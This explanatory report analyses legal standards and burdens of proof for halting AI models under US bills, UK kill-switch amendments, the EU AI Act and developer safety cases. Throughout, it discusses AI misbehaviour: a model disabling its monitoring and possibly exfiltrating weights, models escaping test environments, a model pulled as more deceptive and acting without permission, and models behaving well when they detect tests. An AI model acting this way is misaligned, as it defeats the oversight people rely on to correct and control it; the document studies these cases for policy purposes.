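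Orders against publishing AI research come closest to the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher point out that by then everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. They expect that a court would demand hard evidence of AI's destructive potential before it let officials classify research. This admission carries some weight because they favour restrictions. A legislator could set a separate, stricter standard for orders against publication, so that researchers at a developer under a halt could still publish their work.

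Prior-restraint law also affects procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor either to license a film promptly or to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it. ARI's 72-hour rule follows nearly the same pattern. If judges treated a halt as a restraint on speech, ARI's rule would be easier to defend than the FRONTIER Act's provisional order, which a developer normally cannot challenge in court for weeks.

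### How Britain changed its standard for terrorism suspects

A legislature that writes a standard of proof into a statute can also change it. The United Kingdom has repeatedly changed the standard for its powers over terrorism suspects who have not been convicted. The home secretary can impose a curfew on a suspect, require an electronic tag, and limit the use of phones and bank accounts. These orders were called control orders until 2011 and are now called terrorism prevention and investigation measures.

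| Law passed in | What the home secretary needed | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism | 1 year, renewable without limit |
| 2011 | Reasonable belief | 2 years |
| 2015 | Balance of probabilities | 2 years |
| 2021 | Reasonable belief | 5 years |

In 2015 David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, recommended raising the standard of proof. Parliament did so in an Act that also made the measures harsher by restoring the power to make suspects move to another part of the country.

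The 2021 change followed two attacks in London by convicted terrorists who had left prison. The government first wanted to return to reasonable suspicion, but settled for reasonable belief after opposition in the House of Lords. Jonathan Hall, then the independent reviewer, doubted there was an operational case for the changes. Parliament nevertheless lowered the standard in the same Act that raised the maximum duration from two years to five, although a longer restriction would normally call for more proof.

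Congress would face similar pressure after a serious AI incident. Because *Addington* rests on the Constitution, Congress could not lower the standard for indefinite civil commitment below clear and convincing evidence in the ordinary case. Companies probably have no such constitutional protection, so Congress could lower a high standard in an AI statute whenever it wanted. ARI's blueprint would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least give legislators one scheduled occasion to reconsider the standard without reacting to an incident.

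### Britain's proposal for last-resort powers

British legislators have also proposed a power to shut down AI systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with help from the campaign group ControlAI (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). The House of Commons had not considered his clause, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), by 3 June, and the Bill moved to the House of Lords that month. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version there, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

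His clause would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems deployed on a substantial scale. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone or something has compromised an important network or information system, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

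This standard is well below clear and convincing evidence, and the clause weakens it further, because the minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe there is a reasonable likelihood. However, the network must already have suffered a compromise, so a minister could not use the power on laboratory evidence alone.

Such a low standard would be easier to accept for a shutdown of a few days, but the clause sets no time limit. It also does not require the minister to consider a milder measure first. The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

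The High Court could confirm, vary or cancel requirements and order compensation, but it is unclear when a company must be told of its right to go to court. In Sobel's version, this duty applies when officials act against suspected breaches of the rules, such as a failure to hold emergency drills, but does not clearly apply to the original shutdown order. The Lords version inserts a new subsection without updating the cross-references, so the duty now refers to the subsection on criminal penalties. A company could probably still seek ordinary judicial review, but the drafters should fix the wording before anyone has to rely on it.

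The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models there would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. This is a fair point about models running abroad, but a weaker objection to shutting down a system in a British data centre.

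On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment on AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect developers and test their models, with sanctions for companies that refuse. She mentions no power to halt a model. *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026), from the Society for Computers & Law, reports that the government has also declined to commit to a dedicated AI Bill.

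### Proving that milder measures would fail

A compromise could require proof of the danger by a preponderance of the evidence, plus a separate showing that no milder measure would deal with it. California's gun-violence orders already include the second requirement, and Britain's terrorism measures allow only restrictions that the home secretary considers necessary.

The threshold formula somewhat supports this approach. Suppose a lasting order costs ten times as much as the shorter orders in the earlier example, so a needless halt costs 1,000 and needless throttling costs 100. Halting a dangerous system still averts 95 per cent of the feared loss. Throttling either averts 70 per cent of it, as before, or does not work at all, in which case the alternative to a halt is to do nothing. The table gives the probability of danger above which a halt is the best choice.

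| Feared loss | Throttling works | Throttling does not work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.3% | 51.3% |
| 10,000 | 26.5% | 9.5% |

In the first row, clear and convincing evidence is about right if throttling works, and a preponderance if it does not. An official who shows that throttling would fail therefore removes most of the reason for the higher standard. In the second row, even a preponderance is too strict. But officials can easily exaggerate a feared loss, and a judge would have trouble checking whether it is 10,000 or 1,000. A judge can check much more easily whether anyone tested a milder measure.

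A statute should require an official to show that both parts together are more likely than not to be true. If she is 60 per cent sure that the model is dangerous, and 60 per cent sure that milder measures would fail if it is, she has a preponderance on each part, but the probability that both are true is only 36 per cent. If she were 80 per cent sure of each, that probability would be 64 per cent, which would meet the standard.

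The engineer already knows that blocking the model's commands would stop it from working. She would still have to consider going back to an earlier version, limiting access to a small group of vetted users, or using a separate monitoring system that the model cannot reach. A statement that these lesser measures are inadequate should not be enough without evidence. Testers could try each measure on a sealed copy and record whether the model still interfered with its monitoring. If it did, a judge could examine the record.

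A developer could abuse this requirement by proposing a new fix every month, each needing more tests. The statute could set a deadline for proposals and let the judge ignore any that inspectors could not test within, say, two weeks. A developer that later found a fix that worked could still ask the court to lift the halt.

Some models may behave well during a test because they detect it, so a successful test of a measure milder than a halt would be less reassuring. Officials should need evidence that the particular model does this before they discount its test results. Otherwise they could discount every test for the same reason and never have to accept a milder measure.

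The requirement also depends on which alternatives exist. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., told a trial judge to look for alternatives to a mental hospital for Catherine Lake, an elderly woman police had found wandering. The judge found none that would give her the supervision she needed, and she stayed in the hospital. If developers build systems in which nobody can disable one function without stopping the rest, officials will almost always be able to prove that milder measures would fail. A law requiring developers to build in controls that disable individual functions would make lasting halts less common.

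For most lasting halts, this compromise is better than clear and convincing evidence, provided a judge makes both findings. It lets the government act on a probable danger that experts still dispute, and it protects the developer when a halt would add little. If the official proves the danger but not that milder measures would fail, the judge should order the best of those measures rather than return the model to full service.

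## How does the EU AI Act match its powers to the evidence?

The European Union already has a law that lets officials demand an AI developer's documents, test its model and have the model withdrawn from the market, while the American bills and British amendments are only proposals. The EU's AI Act gives these powers over general-purpose models to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which exercises many of them through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

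### From an alert to a withdrawal

The main steps are in *Article 90* to *Article 93* of the European Commission's published text of the Act. For each step, the table gives the words that come closest to a standard of proof. In the Act, "systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

| Step | Who decides | What the text requires |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Majority of a scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" |
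| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | Information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office | Too little information to assess compliance, or a need to investigate systemic risks |
| New safeguards (Article 93) | Commission | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" |

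The alert comes from a panel of 60 independent experts. They must describe the facts and give their reasons, so the test closely resembles reasonable suspicion. The panel can also send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of members to vote for the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to act or close the matter, but this period restarts if it asks the panel for more information. An alert does not restrict the developer, and the Commission can act without one.

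Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request documents without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, as US agencies can. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model without evidence that it is dangerous. The Office can do so if the developer's answers do not show whether it complies with the Act, which makes a developer with poor records easier to inspect. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert. In either case, it must first consult a board of national representatives.

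Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, testers evaluating a model may ask for its weights and for as much access as the developer's own staff have. They can also have the developer switch off logs that would record what they do. The developer may object that an outside expert is not independent.

Article 93 requires more evidence for a new safeguard than for a withdrawal. The Commission may request a safeguard against systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". To have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, it only has to meet the general test of "necessary and appropriate", and the text does not require an evaluation first.

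One possible reason is that the Commission might want to withdraw a model because its developer refuses to produce the required documents, even if nobody thinks the model is dangerous. A test based on systemic risk would not fit that case, but the drafters could have applied the test only to withdrawals based on danger.

The harshest measures also restrict only a model's availability on the market. It is unclear whether they would let the Commission stop a developer from training a model or using it internally, as the engineer's company does.

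### What the developer can answer and a court can check

A developer that refuses a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine. Before any request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers during these talks to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the promise binding and take no further action.

The talks are optional, but Article 94 gives developers the hearing rights in the EU's general rules on market surveillance. A company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before officials impose a measure. In an emergency, officials can act first and hear the company afterwards.

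The procedural rules give developers further protection against fines. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can then see the evidence, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read most of the confidential material. These rules do not clearly apply to a withdrawal, so a developer might have to respond to a proposed one without seeing the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly protects companies better against fines than against shutdowns.

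A company can ask the EU's judges to annul a Commission decision that binds it, though Articles 90 to 93 do not mention courts. The decision normally stays in force while the judges consider the case.

The judges would probably look closely at the evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice considered a merger that the Commission had blocked because of its predicted effects on competition. The Court accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex economic assessments, but still expected judges to check that the evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent, and that it could support the Commission's conclusions. This is a standard of review, which governs how closely judges check a decision, rather than a standard of proof, which governs how strong the evidence must be to justify one.

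### The Commission's emergency power

The clearest standard for a quick halt is in the Commission's procedural rules, not in Articles 90 to 93. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on "a prima facie finding of an infringement". This means that the evidence would establish the breach if the developer did not rebut it. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

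The Commission therefore has to show a breach of the law. If the engineer's company had to report the model's attempts to disable its monitoring and did not, the logs and the missing report might be enough to show a prima facie breach. But the Commission could not use this power against a developer that had met every duty, even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

The EU rules set no end date for an interim measure, whereas the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders have one. The EU rules also set no deadline for opening proceedings after an interim measure is imposed.

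A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to keep a model off the market. The Commission adopted these rules under two provisions of the Act, which let it set the detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Blocking a model seems a large power to derive from either provision.

### The route for other AI systems

An AI system is a product, such as a tool that screens job applicants, and may have a general-purpose model inside it. National authorities supervise most systems. Article 79 requires an authority to evaluate a system when the authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

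"Sufficient reason" justifies only the evaluation. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market. The authority has less choice here than the Commission has over models, because Article 79 uses "shall" and Article 93 uses "may".

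These provisional measures need no confirmation to remain in force. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices that the Act prohibits, the period is 30 days.

Many of the best-known systems no longer follow this route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in July, made the AI Office responsible for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

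Under the new rules, the AI Office can open an investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance". A national authority with "reason to suspect" a breach may ask the AI Office to assess the matter. If the authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach, the AI Office must tell it within four months whether it will act. The last phrase presumably requires more evidence than the other two, but the provisions do not specify how much more.

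The AI Office can also enter these companies' premises in the EU. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is "neither arbitrary nor excessive" and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach. But the judge cannot demand documents from the AI Office's case file or review whether the inspection is necessary.

### How the Commission has used its powers

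The Commission sent its first requests for information to model developers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* was online by 26 August.

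Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to some of the most advanced developers and concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Officials could apply that criterion to any company without a tip or a suspicion.

The safety requests followed several incidents. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that models had broken out of their test environments and that a Commission spokesperson told developers it was high time to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, which could speed up evaluations.

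Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It connects those companies with safety rather than copyright, and points out that a request does not establish a breach.

The title of the letters, "Simple request for information", may have confused some recipients. A company does not have to answer a simple request from the AI Office about a system the Office supervises, but it risks a fine if its reply is misleading. Requests to model developers under Article 91 are always mandatory.

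Before the powers took effect, an official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, wanted regulators to focus on the few most capable developers instead of waiting for a major incident. The Act lets the Commission request information and evaluate models before anything has gone wrong.

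In October the Commission published draft procedural rules for the systems that the AI Office supervises. Rijo reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) that the rules cover access to evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines, and that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information.

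### Is this a scale of proof?

A defender of the Act could say that its stronger powers require stronger evidence. Officials can request documents without any suspicion, but they need a serious concern, backed by an evaluation, before they can request new safeguards. EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, so judges would expect stronger reasons for a withdrawal from the market than for a request for information.

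The wording fits this reading badly, especially for the harshest measures. Suppose testers find a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. Their results substantiate the concern, but "serious" could describe either the harm or its probability. One official might consider 30 per cent enough for a flaw that could kill thousands of people, while another might want the flaw to be more likely than not.

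If the second official is right, the Commission cannot request a new safeguard against the risk, yet Article 93 does not expressly stop it from requesting a withdrawal. A developer would argue that a withdrawal can hardly be "necessary" if the evidence does not even justify a safeguard. That argument should usually succeed, but a court might not accept it until long after the developer had withdrawn the model.

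The Act is better understood as a sequence of steps whose evidential terms are undefined. As at the International Criminal Court, officials can use the early steps to gather evidence for the later ones. But they can also skip steps, and the Act does not require greater confidence for harsher measures. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty without a new law by publishing guidance on what it treats as a serious and substantiated concern, and by committing to meet that test before it withdraws a model as dangerous.

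### How long would a withdrawal take?

Suppose the engineer's model is also on sale in Europe, and the scientific panel sends an alert about it. Assume too that the AI Office takes every step in order and the developer cooperates. Most of the time periods below are guesses, because the law lets officials set them.

| Day | What happens | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The panel sends a complete alert | None |
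| 14 | The AI Office requests the logs and the test plan | Two weeks, the legal limit |
| 35 | The developer answers | Three weeks, assumed |
| 49 | The AI Office finds the answer insufficient and requests access to the model | Two weeks, assumed |
| 63 | Testers get access | Two weeks, assumed |
| 119 | Testers report that the model still interferes with its monitoring | Eight weeks, assumed |
| 133 | The developer responds to a proposed withdrawal | Ten working days, the normal legal minimum |
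| 140 | The Commission requests the withdrawal | One week, assumed |
| 154 | The model leaves the EU market | Two weeks, assumed |

The whole process takes about five months. Legal rules set only four weeks of that, and the rest is assumed. Halving the assumed periods would cut the total to three months, and doubling them would raise it to more than nine. A developer that refused to withdraw the model would add delay, because the Commission would have to start proceedings for a fine and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

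The model could stay in service throughout, so this route suits a fault that officials can safely study for months. It would be too slow for a model that might copy its weights to an outside server next week.

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has launched a tool for whistleblowers, so it could hear from the engineer directly instead of waiting for the panel. It could then order interim measures, perhaps within days, if it had prima facie evidence of a breach and an urgent risk. So the quickest way to stop the engineer's model would probably be to show that the company had failed to report an incident. If the company had reported everything properly, the Commission would have to use Article 93, but it could still skip the evaluation if it was willing to defend a withdrawal without one.

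## Who must prove the case, the government or the developer?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that after five months, the EU's testers still can't tell whether the engineer's model is dangerous. The model stays on sale if the Commission has to prove that it is dangerous, but comes off the market if the developer has to prove that it isn't.

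### The default in US law

US law normally puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order. Section 556(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* places it on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled what this means in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Michael Santoro hurt his back and neck at work, was diagnosed with nerve cancer within a few months, and died soon afterwards. His widow claimed compensation, arguing that the injury had disabled him and caused his death. A Labor Department judge thought the evidence was evenly balanced, so the widow won under the department's "true doubt" rule, which gave ties to the claimant. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three, holding that the person seeking an order must lose a tie. According to the insurance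 blog Amequity, the widow lost when the case went back because the evidence was at best evenly balanced.

A government that wants to halt a model bears the burden of proof. If its evidence and the developer's are equally strong, the model keeps running.

Lawyers distinguish this burden from the duty to produce evidence, which only requires a party to offer enough evidence to support its side. That duty can pass back and forth during a case. If the official shows logs in which the model disabled its monitoring, the company has to respond with evidence of its own, such as a plan for a routine test. If the plan leaves the evidence evenly balanced, the company has done enough and the government loses. The three dissenting justices thought Congress had meant only this lighter duty when it wrote section 556(d), because the committee reports on the bill described a burden of "coming forward" with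 evidence.

Section 556(d) covers only formal hearings that a statute requires, and the FRONTIER Act does not clearly require one before a final order. Congress can also assign the burden of proof to someone else. An agency can't do this on its own in a formal hearing because, as the Court objected, every agency could then decide who bears the burden. If Congress wants developers to prove that their models are safe, it should say so in the statute.

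### When the burden changes the result

Who bears the burden of proof matters only in ties under a preponderance standard, but it matters in many more cases under a stricter one. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous and $s$ the probability needed to meet the standard. If the government must prove danger, it can halt the model when $p \geq s$. If the developer must prove safety, the model has to stop when $1-p < s$, or equivalently when $p > 1-s$. The table uses the judges' rough averages for each standard.

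| Standard | Government must prove danger: halt if $p$ is | Developer must prove safety: halt if $p$ is |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | above 50% | 50% or more |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% or more | above 25% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% or more | above 10% |

Under the clear and convincing standard, whether a model with a probability of danger between 25 and 75 per cent stays on depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the earlier invented example, a halt became worthwhile at 26.5 per cent. A legislator who believed those figures could get nearly the right result by making developers prove safety by clear and convincing evidence, which would set the threshold for a halt at 25 per cent.

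Ties in the evidence are also more common than one might expect, because experts may stay evenly split no matter how many test results they see. When they do, who bears the burden of proof matters even under a preponderance standard.

### Licences and safety cases

Governments already put the burden of proof on the company for some dangerous products. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has to show the FDA that it is safe and that it works, and a company that wants to run a reactor has to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Officials do not have to prove that the drug is harmful or the reactor faulty, and they refuse approval if a serious doubt remains.

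*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed considering licences for releasing frontier models and perhaps for developing them. It argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, so regulators would be prudent to assume that the next generation of models could have them. That assumption effectively puts the burden of proof on the developer. The paper also warned that too much regulation could stifle innovation.

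Amodei's June 2026 proposal for a power to block models combines both approaches. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also wanted models to pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do. Under aircraft rules, a design cannot fly until it has been shown to be safe. But an agency that may block only models that "pose unacceptable risk" might have to prove the risk first.

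If the burden of proof shifted from the government to the developer, the developer could meet it with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risks.

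The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and supplies evidence for each. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes four claims that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, is checking at OpenAI. They concern subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
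3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Dividing the argument into separate claims shows an official where it is weakest, but a long argument can look stronger than it is. If the conclusion needs all four claims and each is independently 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them hold is only about 66 per cent. That is enough for a preponderance of the evidence but not for clear and convincing evidence. The conclusion may be more likely than that, because some claims can compensate if others fail. For example, a model that attempts subversion may do little harm if monitors catch it in time.

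How far a safety case moves the burden onto the developer depends on who can reject it. A developer that only has to file one has a duty to produce evidence. If the model can't run until an independent reviewer accepts the safety case, the developer bears the burden of proof.

### What OpenAI did when it could not rule out a danger

In August 2026 OpenAI voluntarily took on a reversed burden of proof. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's internal safety policy. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to restrict work on the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI also held its largest planned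 training run while staff gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended.

When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is reasonable for a single task, which staff can restart after checking, but it would be much harsher for a model that hospitals use.

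OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI's complexity makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

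*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then conduct a review, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the safety case, staff must pause every affected run.

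By November OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring a review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but on stronger evidence than an unresolved doubt. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

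The weakness of this procedure is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the burden. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to meet the release date. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security reports seriously. The new vetoes might have changed that outcome, but the people who hold them still work for the company and want its models to succeed.

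### Should developers have to prove safety?

The best argument for shifting the burden of proof to developers is that they hold nearly all the evidence. According to thezvi, outside evaluators need OpenAI to give them unfinished versions, source code, training data and access to its monitoring systems to assess its models. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that secrecy leaves safety verification largely to developers or evaluators they hire. A developer that must prove its model is safe has to test it, but if the government bears the burden, the developer may benefit from not testing, because the results could be used as evidence against it.

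A common rule could also protect careful companies from careless rivals. OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that passing each new capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". It complained that its September pause in training had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist had already urged developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold. In its statement, OpenAI did not name anyone to enforce the rule.

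The strongest objection to making developers prove safety is that it may be impossible. "There isn't any settled science for how to develop AI safely," Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). One logged failure can prove that a fault exists. But to be 95 per cent sure that a model fails less than once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and the result covers only the situations they tried. A licensing law that requires developers to prove safety would in effect be a ban if none of them could do so.

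Legislators who want a ban should vote on one openly, so that nobody spends years preparing applications that cannot succeed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to do this with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Large companies may also gain from a reversed burden. A $20 million safety case would be a minor expense for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but it might make a start-up with $50 million give up. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei's plans would let companies with armies of lawyers write the rules and shut others out. The worry has some basis, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found their own standards body by early 2027. Legislators could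 exempt small developers, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. Publicly funded testing would reduce small developers' costs without exempting them.

Le Pogam also complains that nobody would keep the regulator in check. An official who doesn't have to prove anything can refuse a company she dislikes by saying she isn't convinced. The export rule that Commerce used against Anthropic in June came close to this, because its "presumption of denial" meant the company had to overcome a doubt that officials had never explained.

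US law has a partial answer. According to the Senate report on the Administrative Procedure Act, which the Supreme Court quoted in *Greenwich Collieries*, no agency may "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence". Once an applicant presents a credible case, the agency must rebut or accept it. An AI licensing law should adopt the same rule and require written reasons for every refusal. Otherwise the protection might not extend beyond formal hearings.

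A developer that has to prove safety may also produce impressive paperwork that conceals problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry complied formally while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts. The dissenting report in OpenAI's procedure should help with this, but only if its author can displease the training team without being penalized.

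The case for reversing the burden is much stronger before release, when nobody outside the company depends on the model. A sensible law could therefore require developers to prove that a model is safe before a major release, and the government to prove that a model is dangerous before halting one already in lawful use. The engineer's model would fall between these two cases, because employees rely on it but the public does not.

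### Ways to divide the burden

Legislators could split the burden of proof, shifting it to the developer after officials have made a first showing. The Supreme Court approved such a rule in *NLRB v. Transportation Management Corp.* (1983), a dispute over whether an employer had sacked a worker for union activity. The worker's side had to prove that hostility to the union contributed to the dismissal. The employer then had to prove that it would have sacked him anyway. In *Greenwich Collieries*, the Court kept this rule because the burden moved only after the worker's side had proved its own part of the case.

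The same approach would suit the engineer's case. The official would have to prove that the model sent commands to disable its monitoring. The company would then have to prove its claim that this was a routine test. The company knows which tests it ran, and it would be unfair to make the official prove that no test was run anywhere in the company.

The government's first showing should meet at least the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe." If reasonable suspicion were enough, officials could force a developer to prove its innocence on the basis of one employee's account, and they would have little reason to investigate.

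A statute could also count missing records against the developer. How much a gap proves depends on how often honest companies have one. Suppose an official puts the chance of a real incident at 40 per cent, and the server logs for that day are missing. If companies lose such logs 60 per cent of the time after a real incident and 30 per cent of the time otherwise, the probability rises only to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 57\%.$$

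If the law requires developers to keep secure logs, honest companies might lose them only 2 per cent of the time. The same gap in the logs would then raise the probability to about 95 per cent. A duty to keep records therefore makes a missing record much stronger evidence. OpenAI's guidelines already call for tamper-proof records of what models do in training, tests and internal use.

Congress could go further and direct officials to presume that a missing log would have proved the incident happened, unless the developer proves otherwise. That would be too harsh after a fire or an ordinary server failure, but fair if the company deleted the log after learning of the investigation. Outside assessors can take a milder approach. Apollo's agreement lets it report that OpenAI declined to confirm something its employees had told Apollo, and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers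 can decide how much the refusal matters.

Another option is for the government to prove that a model is dangerous and for the developer to prove that it has been fixed. Each side would then have to prove what it is best placed to know. Officials can show from logs and tests that a model disables its monitoring, but only the developer knows exactly what it has changed. Before ordering a lasting halt, officials would still have to show that milder measures would fail. They can test those measures on the existing model, whereas a repair creates a new version they have never seen.

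### Who must prove that a halted model can restart?

Either side could be seeking an order, so section 556(d) gives no obvious answer. In 1945 two New York lawyers' groups noticed the same difficulty with licences. The applicant seemed to be the proponent if the agency granted the licence, but the agency seemed to be the proponent if it refused. A developer that asks officials to lift a halt looks like the proponent, but so does a government that asks to extend it.

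Under the FRONTIER Act, the same evidence could lead to different results depending on who has to prove the case. The secretary bears the burden at the hearing on an order and must make a new finding for each renewal, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not explain who must prove that a developer has met the conditions for lifting an order. If the developer must, its application could fail on evenly balanced evidence in March, for example, and the same evidence might not be enough for the secretary to renew the order in April.

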